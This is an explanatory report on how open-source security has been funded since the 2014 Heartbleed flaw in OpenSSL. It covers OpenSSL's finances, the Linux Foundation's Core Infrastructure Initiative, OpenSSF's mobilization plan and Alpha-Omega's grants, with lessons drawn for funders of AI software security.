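# Funding neglected open-source security: what the record since Heartbleed teaches funders of AI security

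## Why was the software behind Heartbleed so poorly funded?

Open-source software is code published under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and share it. It runs web servers, phones, cars and banks, and most people who rely on it pay nothing for it. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large part of the web. Companies, governments and foundations have since paid to make open-source software safer. AI developers use a great deal of it to build and run their systems.

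### How one library ends up in thousands of products

A project often starts when a programmer writes software they need and shares it. Other people send in corrections and new features. A maintainer, who may be unpaid, reviews those changes, fixes faults and publishes releases. *Avoiding the Success Trap* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2023) describes contributors as including hobbyists, foundations and staff at large companies. No central body plans the overall effort.

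Many open-source projects have a single maintainer, including widely used ones. Josh Bressers of Open Source Security (2025) found that about 7 million of the 11.8 million projects in one catalogue had exactly one maintainer. The catalogue gave no number for another 4 million. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, about 13,000 packages had more than a million downloads in the month Bressers checked, and roughly half of those had one maintainer. These counts leave out casual helpers because registries list only the people who can publish a release, but those are the people who have to get a security fix out.

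Programmers rarely write their own encryption. They add an existing library, which becomes a dependency, meaning software their program needs to work. The library usually has dependencies of its own. Black Duck, which sells code-scanning tools, found open-source code in 98% of the 947 codebases behind its 2026 report, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*. The average codebase held well over a thousand components, and many were dependencies of other dependencies that no developer on the product had chosen, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*. Engineers call the original project "upstream" and everyone who uses or resells its code "downstream". Both fixes and mistakes made upstream can reach every product downstream.

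OpenSSL's founders announced it in January 1999 as the work of "a worldwide community of volunteers" (message reproduced in Ericson, 2026, *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*). The library implements TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses, and a great deal of other software depended on it. Apache and nginx, the two leading open-source web servers, used it, as did mail servers, databases and private networks. After the flaw became public, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops.

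### What the bug did

TLS has an optional feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still connected. Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL's version of it:

1. One computer sends a short message, together with a number giving the message's length.
2. The other computer copies that many bytes into a reply and sends them back.
3. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte and state a length of about 64,000.
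4. The server returned the one byte, followed by some 64,000 bytes of whatever lay next to it in memory.

That memory could hold passwords, private messages or the secret key the server used to prove its identity. Each request yielded at most 64 kilobytes, but an attacker could repeat it indefinitely. The security firm Codenomicon attacked its own servers from outside and obtained secret keys, user names, passwords and business documents. *The Heartbleed Bug*, the firm's account, reports that the attack left nothing abnormal in the logs. The fix was a length check that takes up two lines on one of Ericson's slides.

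A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each known vulnerability a CVE number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The OpenSSL (2014) advisory lists Heartbleed as CVE-2014-0160. Codenomicon had received a second number for the same flaw and had to ask people not to use it. Spotting such duplicates is part of triage, which means checking whether a reported vulnerability is real, new and serious, and deciding what to do first.

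Estimates of how many sites were vulnerable vary with what people counted. An early figure of 66% of secure sites was the combined market share of Apache and nginx. It was too high because many of those servers ran older versions of OpenSSL or offered no encrypted service. Netcraft found the heartbeat feature enabled on 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its survey, covering about half a million certificates. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular sites were vulnerable, as were at least 44 of the top 100. The two results are compatible if popular sites had upgraded sooner to the OpenSSL release that introduced the flaw. They may have done so because that release also added the newest versions of TLS.

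The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014, and Google patched its own servers before telling OpenSSL on 1 April. A day later Codenomicon found it independently. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the people who know about a vulnerability keep it private until a fix is ready, then publish both together. Because two groups now knew about the bug, OpenSSL hurried its release out on 7 April. Red Hat and Debian, which package OpenSSL for their own users, had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none.

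### Two thousand dollars a year

Steve Marquess raised money for OpenSSL through a company called the OpenSSL Software Foundation. Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, he described the foundation's finances in an essay, which Zeus News published in full. Outright donations came to about $2,000 a year. Poul-Henning Kamp, a veteran open-source developer, calculated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours a year to look after more than half a million lines of code. At the foundation's own consulting rate of $250 an hour, it would have paid for eight hours.

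The $2,000 was never the project's whole income, though some accounts treat it that way. The foundation also sold consulting and support contracts, which Marquess told a radio reporter brought in "quite a bit", though less than $1 million (WFIT, *Who Should Pay to Keep the Internet's Locks Secure*, 2014). But OpenForum Europe wrote 16 months after Heartbleed that OpenSSL's resources had come exclusively from small individual donations.

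The project had money, but nearly all of it paid for specific work that customers wanted, such as new features, help with unusual hardware, or certification under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption products. The contracts very rarely covered reviewing code, tidying it or managing releases. Marquess thought the certification work arguably made the code worse, while taking up people the project could not spare.

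Selling more contracts would not have helped either, because about $100,000 of signed work was already waiting for a qualified developer with time to do it. OpenForum Europe puts the team at 11 people. Only Stephen Henson had no other job, and Marquess wanted at least six people working without another job. The publicity after Heartbleed brought in roughly 200 donations in a week, most of them $5 or $10. They totaled about $9,000, enough to pay for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate.

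Thin staffing surely made a mistake like Heartbleed more likely to slip through, but that doesn't show that a given sum would have stopped this one. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have uncovered the bug. Marquess points out, however, that the OpenSSL team did review the code, which was written by a co-author of the heartbeat specification, and saw nothing wrong. Academics who specialised in OpenSSL also missed the bug, as did companies and governments with far larger budgets.

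### Why the users did not pay

The standard explanation is free riding. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats a system's reliability as a public good, meaning that once anyone has paid for it, everyone benefits. In the simplest version there are *n* identical users. Each gains *v* if the system works, and each unit of effort costs *c*. The chance that the system works, *P*, depends on the users' total effort *X*, with diminishing returns. A user deciding alone stops adding effort when the next unit would cost more than it brings that user:

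*v* · *P*′(*X*) = *c*

For the users taken together, effort is worth adding until

*n* · *v* · *P*′(*X*) = *c*

Only the second equation includes the number of users. As more people use a library, the effort that should go into it increases, but the effort its users will volunteer stays the same.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. Suppose the chance of failure is *e*^(−*X*), where *X* is the users' total effort, and a working system is worth ten units of effort to each of 1,000 users. Users acting alone stop at a total of 2.3 units, and the system fails one time in ten. The best outcome for the group takes 9.2 units, which reduces failure to one time in 10,000. Four times the effort makes failure a thousand times rarer, but no single user has a reason to put in the extra effort.

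In Varian's model, when users differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. Google's discovery of Heartbleed fits this rather well, though Codenomicon, a company selling security tests, also found the bug within days for its own reasons.

Open-source users have a lot at stake. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the world's widely used open-source software once from scratch would cost $4.15 billion, and that the software is worth $8.8 trillion to the firms using it, according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2024). Their estimate of its value is uncertain, ranging from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on assumptions, but even the low end is more than 600 times the cost of rewriting.

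Many companies do contribute to open source, which seems to contradict the free-rider account. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey with 567 usable responses, in which 72% of organisations contributed in some way and put the benefits at 2.5 times the costs. These are respondents' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation promotes open source. Much of the return comes from getting a company's own changes accepted upstream, which saves its engineers from redoing them for every new release, at about 60 hours each time. That gives companies a good reason to contribute features, but not to spend a week reading a stranger's code for errors. OpenSSL's contracts before 2014 also favoured features over code review.

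A more mundane explanation, from Kamp's *Quality Software Costs Money*, is that large companies often don't know what software they are using. Kamp asked the users of Varnish, a program that speeds up websites, to pay for its upkeep. Smaller firms paid, but all except one of the big corporations with huge amounts of traffic running through it did not. Kamp argues that the head of technology in a small firm knows which open-source programs the business runs on, while in a large firm the request gets lost before it reaches anyone who could approve it.

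The two explanations lead to different remedies. Telling companies what software they depend on should bring in money if the problem is ignorance, but not if they are waiting for someone else to pay. Heartbleed made companies aware of their dependence on OpenSSL almost immediately. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014) reported that the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a pooled fund backed by large technology companies, on 24 April 2014. That quick response counts in favour of Kamp's view, though free riding would become visible later, once the publicity had faded.

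### Four things money can buy

A funder who wants safer software can pay to find faults, fix them, prevent them, or keep people in place to do all three, but paying for one of these does not provide the others.

Finding vulnerabilities takes skilled people with time to look for them. For two years nobody reported Heartbleed, and then two teams found it within two weeks of each other. Both teams were outside the OpenSSL project and worked for companies that paid for security research.

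Writing the tiny fix was only a small part of the job. Someone also had to triage the report, prepare a release and warn the right people, and then every operator downstream had to install the update. Two months after disclosure, 3% of the https sites among the top million were still vulnerable. Many operators also needed new keys, in case attackers had copied the old ones. Of the popular sites still exposed two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which made the replacement worthless. Some of this work is easy to speed up. Durumeric and colleagues emailed a randomly chosen half of the network contacts responsible for vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of those contacts had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed.

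Prevention might have meant leaving out the heartbeat feature or deleting old code. Ordinary websites did not need the heartbeat, but OpenSSL turned it on by default, and operators had to rebuild the library to turn it off. Kamp complained that OpenSSL still supported 16-bit Windows in 2014. It is hard to persuade sponsors to fund this kind of work because they can't see the problems it prevents.

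Keeping people takes even longer. Kamp argues that good programmers want stable jobs, like anyone else, and that a maintainer who is looking for the next sponsor is not thinking about the code. OpenSSL (2023) similarly reported that its sponsorships varied from year to year and were never steady enough to hire anyone on. A donor can pay for an audit in a month, but developing another programmer like Stephen Henson takes longer. OpenSSL could not staff $100,000 of contracts, which suggests that experienced people were scarcer than money in 2014.

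Large sums did arrive after April 2014, first from companies and later from governments and foundations. Which of these four things did the money buy, how long did the results last, and how much of the experience applies to the code, model files and build systems that AI companies use to make their products?

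## What did the Core Infrastructure Initiative achieve?

The first large sum came from companies that used OpenSSL. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, spent the night of 23 April 2014 calling technology firms, and the foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative the next day. Thirteen companies pledged $100,000 a year each for three years, or $3.9 million in all. Time's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Plan $3.6M for Open Source Projects After Heartbleed Bug* gave a lower total because it counted only 12 companies.

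Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce joined in May. Eighteen companies at $300,000 each makes $5.4 million, the figure Zemlin gave eWeek at the end of that month. Early in 2015 he put the commitments at roughly $5.5 million, according to eWeek (2015). Nearly all the commitments on record were therefore made within about five weeks of the launch, while Heartbleed was still in the news. One would expect this if most companies were free riding, but another possibility is that nobody asked the rest, since Zemlin had mainly called people he already knew.

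### Who decided

A steering committee of the Linux Foundation and the companies that funded the Initiative chose the projects and approved the grants. Seven volunteers on an advisory board told the committee which projects most needed help. They included the security writer Bruce Schneier, the Linux developer Alan Cox and the cryptographer Matthew Green. The Linux Foundation (2014) described Green as a co-founder of the Open Crypto Audit Project, which received the money to audit OpenSSL. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but they make it more important to publish the details of each grant. Zemlin told eWeek in May 2014 that the Initiative did not disclose sums for individual projects, although it later released several.

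The Initiative had no director of its own until June 2015, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation Invests $452,000 in Open Source Security Projects*. The Linux Foundation then hired Emily Ratliff, a security engineer who had worked at AMD and IBM. By then the committee met every quarter and renewed grants a year at a time (Linux Foundation, 2015).

Applicants had to say how their work would improve security and which milestones they expected to reach. Nicko van Someren of the Initiative described the process in a 2017 interview in Linux Pro Magazine, *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*. The Initiative and its advisers voted on each proposal and sometimes attached conditions, such as keeping the code in Git, which records every change. They renewed a grant if work remained, the team was making progress and the project was still a priority. This gave the funder a good deal of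 control, but a maintainer deciding whether to leave a job could count on only a year of income.

### Where the money went

The table combines the sums the Linux Foundation announced with a later public tally that appears to rest on the Initiative's 2016 annual report.

| Recipient | Purpose | Known sum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Two full-time developers | $550,000 |
| Open Crypto Audit Project | Security audit of OpenSSL | $95,000 |
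| Reproducible Builds | Letting anyone check that a finished program matches its published source code | $250,000 |
| TIS Interpreter | A code-analysis tool that raises no false alarms, tried first on OpenSSL | $192,000 |
| Network Time Protocol (NTP) | Software that keeps computers' clocks in step | $180,000 |
| NTPsec | A rival version of the NTP software | $150,000 |
| Linux Kernel Self Protection Project | Making flaws in Linux harder to exploit | $80,000 |
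| GnuPG | Encrypting email and verifying software packages | $60,000 |
| The Fuzzing Project | Feeding programs malformed input to expose faults | $60,000 |
| OpenSSH | Secure remote access to computers | $50,000 |
| OWASP ZAP | A security-testing tool | $23,000 |
| Bouncy Castle | An encryption library | $15,000 |
| Education | Teaching good development practice | $120,000 |
| Research | Analysing popular open-source projects | $120,000 |

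These lines add up to $1.95 million, a little over a third of what companies had committed. The tally is probably incomplete. For example, it shows only the original $60,000 for GnuPG, although the committee renewed that annual grant in 2015. Later grants and running costs may account for much of the remaining committed money.

The Initiative spent a third of its itemised money on OpenSSL and its audit. The share rises to 43% with TIS Interpreter, whose developers also used OpenSSL as their test case. A fund set up to protect the internet's shared infrastructure therefore spent heavily on the project that had just failed publicly. OpenSSL needed the help, but this spending fits poorly with the Initiative's stated aim of acting before crises happen.

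The GnuPG grant came closer to that aim. Werner Koch, who ran the project almost alone, was going broke when the Initiative awarded the $60,000 in early 2015. A month later, his situation attracted wide attention, and Facebook, Stripe and other donors gave more than $100,000 within a week, exceeding the Initiative's grant, according to the Linux Foundation.

### OpenSSL before and after

The fullest account of OpenSSL's recovery is Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Walden analysed the project's code, vulnerability records and policies up to the end of 2019 and interviewed one developer, Rich Salz.

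Before Heartbleed, two main developers carried the project. It had no written policy on releases or vulnerabilities, and it still supported a version first released in 2005. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were open, some of them for years. The changes then came in this order:

1. In June 2014 the team published a roadmap that listed its own failings, including the backlog, the tangled code and the lack of review.
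2. In July it began to require a core team member to approve every change.
3. Late in the year the developers met face to face for the first time in 15 years, with the Initiative's support. They drafted a release strategy, a style guide and a security policy.
4. By December the project had 15 members, four of them funded to work full time. The Initiative paid for two, Stephen Henson and Andy Polyakov, and donations paid for the other two.
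5. That month the team published the release strategy, which set dates for dropping old versions.
6. In February 2015 it reformatted all the supported code in a single style, and then spent months simplifying it.
7. In August 2015 it adopted continuous integration, meaning that a server rebuilds and tests the software as developers make changes.
8. In 2017 it raised the review requirement to two approvals, one of them from the project's management committee.

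The meeting may well have been the programme's best use of money, since it led to three of the missing policies. The July review rule probably mattered less than it seems. A team member had reviewed the Heartbleed code before it was added, so a rule requiring one reviewer would not have stopped the bug, though a second reviewer might have caught it.

OpenSSL's developers also deleted 315 source files over about two years, many of them supporting obsolete computers or insecure protocols. The code shrank by about 11% around February 2015, but it began growing again in 2016 as the team added features. The number of automated tests rose from fewer than 50 in the version affected by Heartbleed to 152 in the version current in 2019.

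Contributions increased too. Walden counted 51 people who had written changes before Heartbleed and 554 afterwards, though 331 of the 554 contributed only once. The count of 51 is probably too low, because the system OpenSSL used for most of its early life recorded who entered a change, not who wrote it. The number of changes per month, a better measure, roughly tripled.

Zemlin wrote in the Linux Foundation's *Announcing Rapid Progress on Core Infrastructure Initiative* that the Initiative would not prevent every security problem but hoped to make such problems less frequent and less severe. Reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL at first became more frequent. The project reported 64 in the 16 years before 2014, 91 in 2014–2016 and 22 in 2017–2019. The last figure is about seven a year, the same rate as in the four years before Heartbleed. Average severity, on a ten-point scale, fell from 5.6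 before 2014 to 4.2 in 2017–2019.

Walden seems right to argue that the vulnerability count is a poor measure of security, because few vulnerabilities are reported in a project that nobody examines. Of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed, so most of the surge came from clearing out old faults. The figure of five is somewhat flattering, because attackers had also had less time to work on the newer code. Walden documents a new policy for handling vulnerabilities but did not measure how quickly the team answered reports before and after, which is what matters most to someone reporting a flaw.

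The audit contributed little to the surge. In 2015, the auditors reviewed first the encryption code and then the code that handles TLS connections. They examined the unreleased development version so that the team could fix flaws before release. OpenSSL (2016) reported that the audit found no flaw of moderate or higher severity in any released version. Only one of the project's vulnerability notices credits the auditors as the source.

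The auditors' five broader recommendations probably did more good. The auditors had noticed, for instance, that OpenSSL still assembled outgoing messages by manipulating bytes directly, which had already caused one flaw. In response, the developers wrote a set of safe functions and converted all the TLS message-building code to use them. They also split up most of the overlong functions the auditors had listed and made fuzz testing a regular part of the project. This took a year or more of programming, which was possible because OpenSSL now had people with time for it. An audit in 2013 would have gone to a team that could not keep up with its existing bug reports.

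### A checklist for good practice

The Initiative launched its Best Practices Badge in 2015. Projects certify themselves against 66 criteria, including whether they explain how to report a vulnerability, add tests with new features, and let users download the software securely. The criteria cost little to meet, and any project can apply without a grant.

In 2016 volunteers filled in a badge entry for OpenSSL as it had stood in February 2014. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which later took over the badge, now lists the entry on the badge site as *OpenSSL before Heartbleed*. According to the entry, OpenSSL had not acquired a certificate to encrypt its own website, though its software encrypted much of the web. The site did not explain how to contribute or what standard a contribution had to meet. It was unclear whether people should report vulnerabilities in the same way as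 ordinary bugs, and the team had no general plan to run code-analysis tools before a release.

According to Walden, OpenSSL met 62% of the criteria at that point. It earned the badge in February 2016 and later scored 105%, presumably because projects that pass start earning credit towards the next level. OpenSSL had by then encrypted its website and downloads, published instructions for contributing and reporting flaws, and begun analysing its code before each release. Walden found in 2020 that the project still followed the main practices listed in its entry, though it had not updated the entry since 2016.

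This comparison is a useful list of what changed, but weak evidence that OpenSSL became safer, because the Initiative designed the badge with Heartbleed in mind and the volunteers scored the old project in hindsight. The criteria might not have caught the bug either. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, found only one existing code-analysis tool that could have detected it without special configuration, and that tool was hard to use. Wheeler, who later led work on the badge criteria, also thought ordinary test suites would have missed it, because they mostly check that correct input gives correct results.

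Codenomicon found Heartbleed by fuzzing. The Initiative's best-practices badge requires a code-analysis tool but only suggests a fuzzer, so a project can earn the badge without fuzzing. OpenSSF cautions that no set of practices can guarantee that software is free of vulnerabilities.

Uptake was modest at first. By 2017 more than 600 projects had signed up and just over 60 had earned a badge. Van Someren said that even well-run projects often discovered things they should have been doing all along. For a funder, the badge's main value may be that it gives a maintainer a list of low-cost tasks and shows which ones a grant could pay for.

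### Sharing out the credit

Walden's statistics can date OpenSSL's improvement, but they cannot say who caused it. The method fits one trend line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after:

*y* = *α* + *τD* + *β*₁(*t* − *c*) + *β*₂*D*(*t* − *c*) + *ε*

Here *y* is a measure of the code, such as its size, *t* is the month and *c* is the cutoff. *D* is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. *τ* is the sudden jump at the cutoff, *β*₂ is the change in the trend and *ε* is random error. For the code measures, Walden set the cutoff at February 2015 after seeing the jump in the graphs, then confirmed from the project's blog that the clean-up had begun that month. This shows that the code changed sharply. But grants, donations, new contributors and rival projects had all appeared in the ten months before the cutoff, and no formula can separate their effects within a single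 project.

The order of events helps a little in separating the Initiative's effect from that of Heartbleed itself. OpenSSL's developers had apparently stopped acting on reports from Coverity, a commercial code-analysis service, in January 2009. They started again on 5 May 2014, more than three weeks before the Initiative announced its first grants. Programming activity also picked up straight after Heartbleed. Embarrassment and attention were evidently enough to prompt some of this work.

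Companies also helped directly. Salz, who joined OpenSSL a couple of months after Heartbleed, worked for Akamai, which was not among the Initiative's announced backers. Salz helped bring in continuous integration and move the project's code review and issue tracking to the code-hosting site GitHub. Those changes account for a good part of the contrast between OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed.

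Two groups chose to replace OpenSSL instead of repairing it. The OpenBSD project, which produces a security-minded operating system, copied the code and began work on LibreSSL. Google also copied it to create BoringSSL for Android and Chrome, while still paying into the Initiative. Both groups began by removing old algorithms and support for old machines, as OpenSSL did soon afterwards. OpenForum Europe described this as healthy competition. It is plausible that OpenSSL's developers cleaned up their code faster because users now had alternatives, though nobody seems to have tested this.

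The Initiative paid two of OpenSSL's four full-time developers, supported the meeting that produced the main policies, and paid for the audit. Henson already worked on OpenSSL full time, so Henson's grant added few hours, but it presumably moved Henson from customers' contracts to maintenance. The Initiative cannot take credit for the other two developers, Akamai's contribution, the rival projects or the first burst of activity. OpenSSL would probably have improved without the Initiative, but more slowly, and perhaps only until the donations ran out.

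The Initiative provided a smaller share of funding elsewhere. OpenSSH's developers belong to the OpenBSD project, whose foundation raised $573,000 in 2016. The OpenBSD Foundation's *2016 Fund Raising* lists the Initiative as one large donor among many. The biggest single gift came from Smartisan, a Chinese phone maker.

### What it missed

In September 2014, five months after the Initiative began, researchers disclosed Shellshock, a serious flaw in Bash, a command program found on most Linux machines. The Initiative had not funded Bash. It offered the maintainer help only after the disclosure, and no grant to Bash appears among those known. One miss so early is weak evidence of the committee's judgement, since there were far more neglected projects than it could have reached. The Initiative's first Census, an attempt to rank projects by risk, listed more than 170. The tally shows grants to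 about a dozen projects, some of which were testing tools rather than software that the internet ran on.

The Initiative's clearest failure was its funding of timekeeping software. The original NTP project was short of money and staff, and a group of developers had broken away to write NTPsec. The Initiative funded both, and the known grants total $330,000. Zemlin had said in 2014 that it would probably fund competing projects, because open source is about choice. That argument works when there are enough people for two teams. According to Linux Pro Magazine, the grants did little to relieve either shortage and left two hostile projects where there had been one. The Initiative renewed neither grant for 2017.

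Van Someren said that year that the Initiative had more work to do than money to pay for it. Its original pledges ran for three years, but the software needed indefinite maintenance. The Initiative's grants had kept Henson and Polyakov at work but did not give OpenSSL a predictable income, as the project confirmed in 2023 when it remarked on its unsteady sponsorships.

The Linux Foundation appears never to have published an independent evaluation of the Initiative. Walden's study comes closest, but it covers only one project. In April 2018 the US House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the foundation to ask how open-source software could get better support. Eight months later the committee was still analysing the foundation's reply.

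### The case for a small fund

One argument for the Initiative is its low cost. Its known spending on OpenSSL, a library used across the web, was $645,000, which provided two secure salaries, a set of working policies and an outside audit. Van Someren reported that OpenSSL's developers felt they had moved from fixing urgent problems to working on new functions. The December 2018 *Cybersecurity Strategy*, by House Energy and Commerce Committee staff, called the Initiative the clearest sign that companies had begun to act on their dependence on open-source software. It also argued that such support offers some of the best returns in cybersecurity, because an improvement to a shared component reaches everyone who uses it. That reasoning is sound in principle, but the paper did not measure the Initiative's own returns.

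The Initiative also showed that competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon would pool money for software none of them owned, and let a committee decide how to spend it. The Linux Foundation's relative neutrality also made the money easier for some recipients to accept. Linux Pro Magazine observed that some developers who would refuse money from a company would take it from the Initiative. Future funders could copy that arrangement and build on the badge and the Census.

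I would count that as proof that a pooled fund can start quickly and rescue a project that already has capable people.

There is much less evidence that such a fund can keep going once the alarm has passed. In August 2018 the Linux Foundation was planning to expand the Initiative (Kerner, 2018, *The Linux Foundation Set to Improve Open-Source Code Security*). Two years later the foundation merged it with a coalition founded by GitHub's security team to form OpenSSF (OpenSSF, 2022).

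## How did later funders organise the money, and has it lasted?

OpenSSF took over the Initiative's badge and, like the Initiative, depended on money that companies offer after a scare. The next scare came in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record their activity. By then other funders were entering the field, and they decided what to pay for in quite different ways.

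| Funder | Who decides | What it mainly pays for | How long it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | A board made up mostly of member companies; a technical council for small grants | Shared tools, courses and guidance | Year by year |
| Alpha-Omega | Four people, three of them from Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Security staff inside open-source foundations | Short grants, often renewed |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Staff of an agency owned by the German government | Contracts for maintenance work | The length of each contract, within a yearly state budget |
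| Private foundations | Each foundation's own staff and trustees | Research, scientific software, some security work | Usually one to five years |
| Internet Security Research Group | The charity's own board | Running a free service | As long as sponsors keep renewing |

None of the five has a permanent income large enough to cover its work.

### A plan priced at $147.9 million

US officials, companies and open-source foundations met at the White House in January 2022 to discuss how to respond to Log4Shell. In May, OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022) divided the work into ten streams, at a cost of $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second.

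Small groups of specialists drew up the streams within a few weeks. They allowed $300,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and put the margin of error at 50% in either direction. The total leaves out a one-off $10 million campaign to get projects to sign their releases (which appears elsewhere in the same document) and any second-year money for software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components a program contains.

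Outside code reviews and fixes for the problems they found took up $53 million, more than a third of the total. OpenSSF wanted to review 50 critical projects in the first year and 200 in each later year, at a little over $200,000 per review.

Six companies (Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware) pledged just over $30 million at the launch, about a fifth of the $150 million price, according to the Linux Foundation (2022). Brian Behlendorf, who ran OpenSSF, said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that nobody had handed over the cash that day. He had hoped that new kinds of funder, such as cyber insurers, would join, but found that such deals take a long time. By early 2023 OpenSSF had not reached its goal, and he was describing the $150 million as a direction to aim for.

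It is unclear how much of the $30 million was new, because a company could have met its pledge by relabelling money it already spent on open-source security. In an informal poll for the same launch, OpenSSF's backers said they already spent more than $110 million on this work and employed nearly 100 people who did nothing else.

The table compares each stream's price with the results OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega could show. Most of the results come from OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023), which appeared a little over a year into the plan.

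| Stream | Price over two years | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Training developers | $8.0 million | 20,019 enrolments in the basic courses by August 2023 |
| Public dashboard of risky projects | $7.4 million | A prototype; meanwhile Scorecard, which rates projects' security practices from 0 to 10, scanned over a million projects a week |
| Signing releases | $17.0 million | Sigstore, a free signing service, opened fully in October 2022 and had signatures from over 17,000 projects by mid-2023 |
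| Replacing code in error-prone languages | $7.5 million | Grants through Alpha-Omega, including $530,000 in 2023 |
| Emergency response team | $5.75 million | Still a proposal in mid-2023 |
| Scanning the top 10,000 projects | $26.0 million | Alpha-Omega built scanning tools and dropped them in October 2023 |
| Outside code reviews | $53.0 million | About half a dozen named audits by mid-2023 |
| Data on which projects are critical | $3.9 million | Plans to update an existing census |
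| SBOMs | $3.2 million, second year unpriced | Money for a Python tool that handles them |
| Build systems and package registries | $16.2 million | Guidance for registries; npm began to publish signed records of how packages were built |

OpenSSF did best with tools and courses, which cost almost nothing to offer to one more user. Several of them existed before May 2022, so the new pledges explain only part of that success. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, had already adopted Sigstore when the plan came out. Enrolments overstate what a course achieves, since OpenSSF counted the people who signed up but had no measure of whether they then wrote safer code.

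The streams that needed experts to spend hours on each project fell far short. For the emergency team, for example, OpenSSF wanted 30 to 40 vetted programmers on call, so that two or three could join a project for days or weeks when it faced a serious vulnerability. A March 2024 list from OpenSSF (2024) still included a group for the team, but a December list from OpenSSF (2024) had no such group under vulnerability disclosure. Its absence from a slide is weak evidence that the work had stopped. However, Alpha-Omega then made it a goal for 2025 to create a "Corps of Engineers" for small projects in a crisis, which suggests that the need was still unmet.

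Such a team would have helped with Heartbleed, where writing the fix was the easy part, but it is awkward to fund because sponsors would be paying skilled people to be available. In a quiet year, those sponsors would have few results to show.

By 2025 OpenSSF had 117 member organisations. Companies held 18 of the 20 seats on the governing board listed in OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its Technical Advisory Council awarded $663,248 to 14 proposals that year, up from $100,000 for five in 2024. These grants went to OpenSSF's own technical initiatives, for work such as audits, technical writing and development. The report also counts $5.8 million for 14 critical projects among its results, but Alpha-Omega provided that money (OpenSSF, 2026). The two sums total about $6.5 million, less than a tenth of what the plan had called for in its first year.

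### From scanning code to hiring people

Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with a joint $5 million grant, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. Amazon's cloud business agreed to add $2.5 million at the end of the first year, as Scovetta and Winser, two of the fund's leaders, announced. Google and Microsoft then put in another $2.5 million each, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members, Veteran Cybersecurity Expert as General Manager*. That brought the total to $12.5 million by mid-2023.

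Alpha-Omega is attached to OpenSSF but makes its own decisions. Its leadership team consists of Michael Winser, who co-founded the fund while at Google, and one person each from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* records that every significant decision up to then had been unanimous, and that more than 91% of donations reached grant recipients. Four people who agree can act quickly and keep overhead low, but they also share a point of view, since three of them work for the sponsors.

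In Alpha-Omega's name, "Alpha" meant working closely with a few important projects, and "Omega" meant automatically scanning the 10,000 most critical ones. Omega's toolchain found 11 vulnerabilities in important projects in its first year. The leaders abandoned it in October 2023 because they expected a better return from their other work. They concluded in Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) that they were not a software engineering organisation.

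Funders went on paying others to scan open-source code. In 2024 OpenRefactory analysed over 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them severe. Alpha-Omega took this as a sign that open-source projects are "remarkably secure". That is generous, because the search was for the most common kinds of vulnerability and provides little evidence about the others. The fund drew a more convincing lesson from maintainers of small projects, who told it that they did not want more work, however well meant. Many were already giving up their nights and weekends.

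The fund had more success with personal contact. Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, had 719 projects in its dependency graph. Airflow's maintainers picked 16 to approach directly, and some of those projects then improved how they published releases. This is slow work, but the other maintainers had reason to trust the people asking for changes, who used their software.

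### How much did Alpha-Omega give in 2024?

Alpha-Omega's published totals are easy to misread, because they do not all count the same thing.

| Year | Grants | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $2.1 million | Paid out during the year |
| 2023 | $2.84 million | Paid out during the year |
| 2024 | $4.55 million | Used by recipients during the year |
| 2024, second figure | Nearly $6 million | Probably paid out during the year |
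| 2025 | $5.8 million | Described as "invested" |

Alpha-Omega's blog post *Alpha Omega 2024 Annual Report* put the fund's 2024 grants at nearly $4.5 million. A revised copy on OpenSSF's site, Alpha-Omega (2025), put them at nearly $6 million. Neither post explains the difference, but it probably comes from a change in accounting. Starting with 2024, the fund counted grants in the year recipients used the money instead of the year it paid them.

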